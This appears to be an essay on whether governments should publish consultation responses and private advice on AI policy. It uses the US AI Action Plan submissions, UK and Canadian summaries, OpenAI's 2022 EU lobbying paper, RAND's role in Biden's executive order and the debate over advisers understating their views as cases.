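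The government released none of the responses when the deadline passed on 15 March, though some respondents published their own, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). On 24 April the White House (2025) announced the release of the full set of responses, three months before it published the plan. NITRD, the federal office that posted the 10,068 responses, said it had removed duplicates and tried to take out proprietary and sensitive personal details.

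Individuals sent about 93% of the responses, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP. Over 90% of these were very short and hostile to AI, and about 95% concerned copyright, often because the writer feared for artists. About 40% of the individuals gave no name or an obvious pseudonym. IFP judged that the 721 responses from organisations were the most likely to contain substantive policy ideas.

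### What the companies asked for

Publishing the submissions let anyone see what each company wanted. OpenAI complained of a "patchwork" of state laws. Tech Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI and Google both wanted looser rules on training AI with copyrighted material, and that Google wanted protection from liability for how people use its models. Anthropic asked the government to build better tests for dangerous models and to keep the American AI safety institute, which officials were reportedly about to cut deeply.

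Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the submissions closely and used an AI model to sort the full set by outlook. They found that the industry favoured minimal regulation and that arguments for safety were largely absent from its submissions. Anthropic was the notable exception, writing that developers like itself should be required to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them. Universities, think tanks and campaign groups said more about preventing harm and holding companies accountable. IFP found much the same split, and noted that the developers of the most advanced models tended to avoid discussing civil rights, ethics and evidence of risks.

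The sorting is rough, since the two AI models that Carvão and colleagues tried agreed on a respondent's outlook only about 85% of the time. A company that leaves safety out of a 15-page letter may still care about it. The administration had said it wanted to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and remove burdens on business, so anyone hoping to persuade it had good reason to write about those aims. But anyone can check the quotations, and a company that asks one government for less regulation can no longer easily claim elsewhere that it asked for more.

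Outsiders can also check what evidence respondents offered. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests about AI, adjusting for each comment's length. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one from a university or civil society group cited nine or ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

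Tran and colleagues found little sign in the comments that AI companies overwhelm officials with technical material nobody else can match, which is a common fear. Companies may not need to make their case there, because they also have lobbyists, testify to Congress and talk to officials directly. Counting citations also doesn't measure the quality of the sources, and an engineer who describes a failure first-hand may not need to cite anything. Still, the study would have been very hard to do without published comments, and the researchers had to file freedom of information requests to get 146 that agencies hadn't posted.

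### Whose requests ended up in the plan

After the plan came out on 23 July 2025, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with 755 published responses that it attributed to organisations. The plan took up common requests for AI education, data centres and a stronger electricity grid. It left out other common requests for guidance on copyright, a national privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. It gave high priority to fighting "woke AI", which only a few of the organisations had raised.

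In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the topics in the plan with those in the submissions. They concluded that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gave less space to individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives.

This doesn't show that the companies' letters changed anyone's mind. The administration had announced its aims before it asked for views, and those aims were already close to what most of the industry wanted. Distinguishing influence from agreement would require drafts of the plan from before and after officials read the responses, or records of their meetings with companies, and the government released neither with the responses. The public could still see clearly which requests the government had turned down, including the main request from individuals, which was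 about copyright.

### A British summary of 409 responses

The British government asked for views on its AI regulation white paper in March 2023 and got 409 written responses. The outcome page, *AI regulation* (UK government, 2023), contains a summary, the government's reply and a list of the people and organisations that answered the online survey, but not the responses themselves. Officials also consulted 364 people at workshops, roundtables and private meetings. The reply came out in February 2024, more than seven months after the consultation closed.

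In a typical passage, the UK government says that over half of respondents agreed that its principles would cover the key risks of AI if it implemented them effectively. Suppose that 100 people answered such a question, and that 50 of the 60 from AI companies agreed, but only five of the 40 from charities and universities did. It would be true that "over half of respondents agreed", since 55 did, but a reader would not know that nearly everyone outside the industry disagreed. Readers can't tell from the government's summary whether the real answers were split like this.

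When a government does not show who gave which answer, respondents can publish their own. The Publishers Association published its answers as *UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation* (2023), which called the "total exclusion" of intellectual property the proposal's primary flaw. It also notes that the government would publish the names of all respondents and all their answers, "but not linked together". Separating names from answers protects a small firm that criticises a company it depends on, but it also protects the large company, and readers need to know which of the two is speaking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise summarised more than 60 responses to its draft without naming respondents, as its feedback form had promised, and left them free to publish their own.

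Voluntary publication is a poor substitute for an official release, because the groups that publish are those happy to have their submissions read. A trade association wants its members to see it lobbying for them, but a company that has asked for an embarrassing exemption will probably keep its submission private.

### Checking a Canadian summary against the responses

Outsiders who have the responses to a consultation can check the official summaries against them. Canada collected more than 64,600 answers from 11,383 people in 2025 for its national AI strategy, and used AI systems, with human review, to process them. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared two of the official summaries, on education and on trust, with what people had written.

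Mahajan used software that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured how close each person's response was to the nearest sentence in the official six-sentence summary. For comparison, the software repeatedly picked six responses at random and treated them as the summary. The official summaries scored 9.1% and 8.0% worse than the random picks. Members of the public may write more like each other than like officials, though, and that alone would favour the random picks.

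The study also counted 16.9% of people in one consultation and 15.3% in the other as excluded. Mahajan set the cut-off at one standard deviation below the average, and about 16% of any bell-shaped set of scores falls below that point, so these figures are less meaningful than they seem.

In the consultation on trust, 88% of the 193 people whose answers expressed distrust of technology and oversight fell below the line, compared with none of the 503 whose answers were about building public trust in AI. But fewer than 1% of the people sceptical of AI in education were below it. The summaries seem to have done fairly well at covering doubts about how to use AI, and much worse at covering the views of people who rejected AI and its oversight altogether. A minister who read only the summary on trust would have underestimated how many such people there were.

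### OpenAI's white paper for Brussels

In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act. The public first saw it in June 2023, after Billy Perrigo of TIME obtained it from the European Commission through an access request. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) compared it with the company's public statements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just spent a month touring world capitals and calling for global regulation of AI. In May he had asked the US Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful systems.

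The main argument of the paper was that OpenAI's general-purpose systems, such as the language model GPT-3, should not count as "high risk", a label that brings the Act's strictest duties. The European Parliament approved its version of the Act six days before TIME's story, and that version already met several of OpenAI's requests. The law that the EU finally adopted in 2024 looks similar on these points:

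| What OpenAI asked for in 2022 | What the 2024 law does |
|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default | Doesn't, but puts separate duties on their developers, including safety tests for the most capable models |
| Drop a proposal to label systems high risk if their text or images could pass as human work | Leaves it out and relies on disclosure and labelling, as OpenAI had suggested |
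| Exempt minor uses in education and hiring, such as drafting exam questions | Exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions, but not if they profile people |

"They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. That is largely true, but OpenAI's request may not have been the reason. Microsoft and Google, far bigger companies with longer experience in Brussels, had lobbied for much the same thing. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had requested the paper, and that it supported the separate category for powerful general-purpose models.

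The charge of hypocrisy is weaker than it first looks, because Altman's tour came eight months after the paper and ChatGPT had appeared in between. Someone could also consistently want licences for future systems far more powerful than GPT-3 and light rules for GPT-3 itself. But OpenAI was telling the public that it wanted regulation, and people judging that claim would have liked to know what it said when an actual regulation was proposed. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, summarised the paper as "trust us to self-regulate".

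The delay mattered more than the tone. If the Commission had posted the paper in September 2022, Leufer and others could have answered it point by point while legislators were still drafting the exemptions. Nine months later, they could comment only on a text that Parliament had already approved, although the final negotiations were still to come. Little in TIME's account of the paper needed to stay private, either. Much of the paper described OpenAI's own safety measures, which companies usually like to advertise.

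### RAND and the argument for quiet advice

People who advise governments privately have a respectable case. Suppose a research group notices that a badly chosen threshold in a draft rule would exempt Larch's model from testing. If the group calls the official responsible, she can correct the number that afternoon. If it issues a press release instead, her minister may defend the mistake for months to avoid looking foolish. Officials also tend to show early drafts to people who won't embarrass them, so a discreet adviser sees the mistake sooner.

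The best-known dispute about this kind of influence concerns RAND, a large American research institute. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. The story relied partly on a recording of an internal RAND meeting. That year RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on catastrophic AI risks. The foundation's money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics thought this network of funders was steering Washington's attention towards speculative disasters and away from harms AI was already causing.

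RAND confirmed that its staff had been involved, and defended giving policymakers research and advice as its job. That defence is partly fair, because governments often ask research institutes for help with drafting, and an official who knew nothing about AI would have been foolish not to. The interests were not really hidden either, since Open Philanthropy listed its grants on its website. But the public couldn't see which adviser had influenced which clause, so someone who thought the reporting rule was aimed at the wrong danger didn't know whom to argue with until after Biden had signed it.

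Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Campaigning publicly for the rule, rather than advising quietly, would probably not have saved it, because any president can revoke a predecessor's order. Trump's own order of June 2026 revived the idea of giving officials early information about new models. If anything, this supports the view that RAND's advice was reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether people should have known where the advice came from.

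### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

While critics of RAND worried that advisers were getting too much of what they wanted, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the London AI safety company Conjecture, complained that advisers were not saying what they wanted. Their October 2023 essay, "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", argued that many people in AI safety believed companies should stop trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people at everything, but publicly backed much milder measures in order to seem reasonable.

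The argument is partly about honesty and partly about coordination. Five advisers might each privately want a halt but recommend only more testing, because each assumes that a minister would find a halt extreme. The minister then hears five experts agree that testing is enough. A sixth adviser who calls for a halt now looks like a crank, and the other five take this as proof that they were right to keep quiet.

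Other safety researchers reasonably replied that recommending the best policy you think you can get is not a lie. Earlier the same month, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued publicly that companies' promises to pause if their models failed safety tests were the most realistic route to a pause. He may have been wrong, but he wasn't hiding anything. Paul Christiano, a researcher who supported similar policies, wrote that month that a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further. An official who read Christiano's post would have learned both what he thought would be safest and what he was recommending for now.

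That seems the right standard for advisers, and it answers most of the essay's complaint. An adviser can recommend a modest step without deceiving anyone if the same document says how large the adviser thinks the danger is and what else might be needed. The essay is right about advisers who leave that part out. Publication makes leaving it out riskier, because colleagues who have heard the adviser's real opinion in private can compare it with the text.

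Events since then suggest that advisers who speak frankly lose less access to governments than discreet advisers feared. In April 2024 the American AI safety institute made Christiano its head of AI safety, though he had published alarming estimates of the danger for years. VentureBeat had reported a month earlier that some government staff objected to him, mainly because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that puts much of its money into preventing catastrophes. In Britain the campaign group ControlAI, whose founder used to work at Conjecture, told politicians bluntly that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The Guardian reported that by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

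Both of these cases are successes, and it is harder to find people whom officials stopped inviting after a frank letter. A parliamentarian's signature is also much easier to get than a change in the law. But the two cases make it hard to argue that officials will listen only to advisers who understate their fears.

### What publishing responses costs

If a government publishes every consultation response, many may be duplicates. American agencies sometimes receive hundreds of thousands of comments on one rule, many of them copies of a campaign's form letter. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes counting such letters as a sign of how much people care but not as separate technical evidence, and telling the public how much weight each kind of comment gets. This seems sensible, and it would also help if agencies reported how many duplicates they removed, because readers of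 the cleaned-up Action Plan responses can't tell how large any letter campaign was.

Even without copied letters, a consultation can't measure public opinion as a poll does, because people choose whether to reply. When Britain consulted on copyright and AI, 88% of online respondents wanted AI companies to need a licence in every case, according to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025). Writers and musicians had an obvious reason to reply. Complete Music Update (2025) reported that technology companies mostly took the other side. Publishing such a percentage without saying who replied can mislead people more than publishing nothing, which is an argument for releasing the responses along with the count.

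Language models will make the problem worse, because one person can now produce a thousand letters that don't look like copies. The models could also help someone without a lawyer understand a proposal and write a useful reply. Arsenault and Kreps point out in *Whose voice counts?* (2026) that groups with more resources may still be better placed to use these tools.

Confidential information is a more serious difficulty. Under the Action Plan's rules, Larch could have described its general approach to safety but not an unreleased model's weaknesses, which officials would most like to know about. The usual solution is a public response with a confidential annex. This works tolerably well if the company discloses in the public part that the annex exists and what it is about. Readers would then know that Larch had told officials something about attacks on water systems, and MPs with the right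 clearance could ask to see the annex.

The last worry is that respondents will write for journalists, investors and supporters instead of the official who has to decide. Some do, but OpenAI's two submissions support this worry less than one might expect. The company asked Brussels for lighter rules in a private submission in 2022, and asked Washington for lighter rules in 2025 in a letter it knew would be public. Publicity did not stop it from saying what it wanted. However, the politics had changed by 2025, and asking for deregulation was hardly embarrassing when the administration had invited such requests. A better test would be a company that wanted something unpopular with both the public and the government of the day, but such a company would probably ask for a meeting instead of putting its request in writing.
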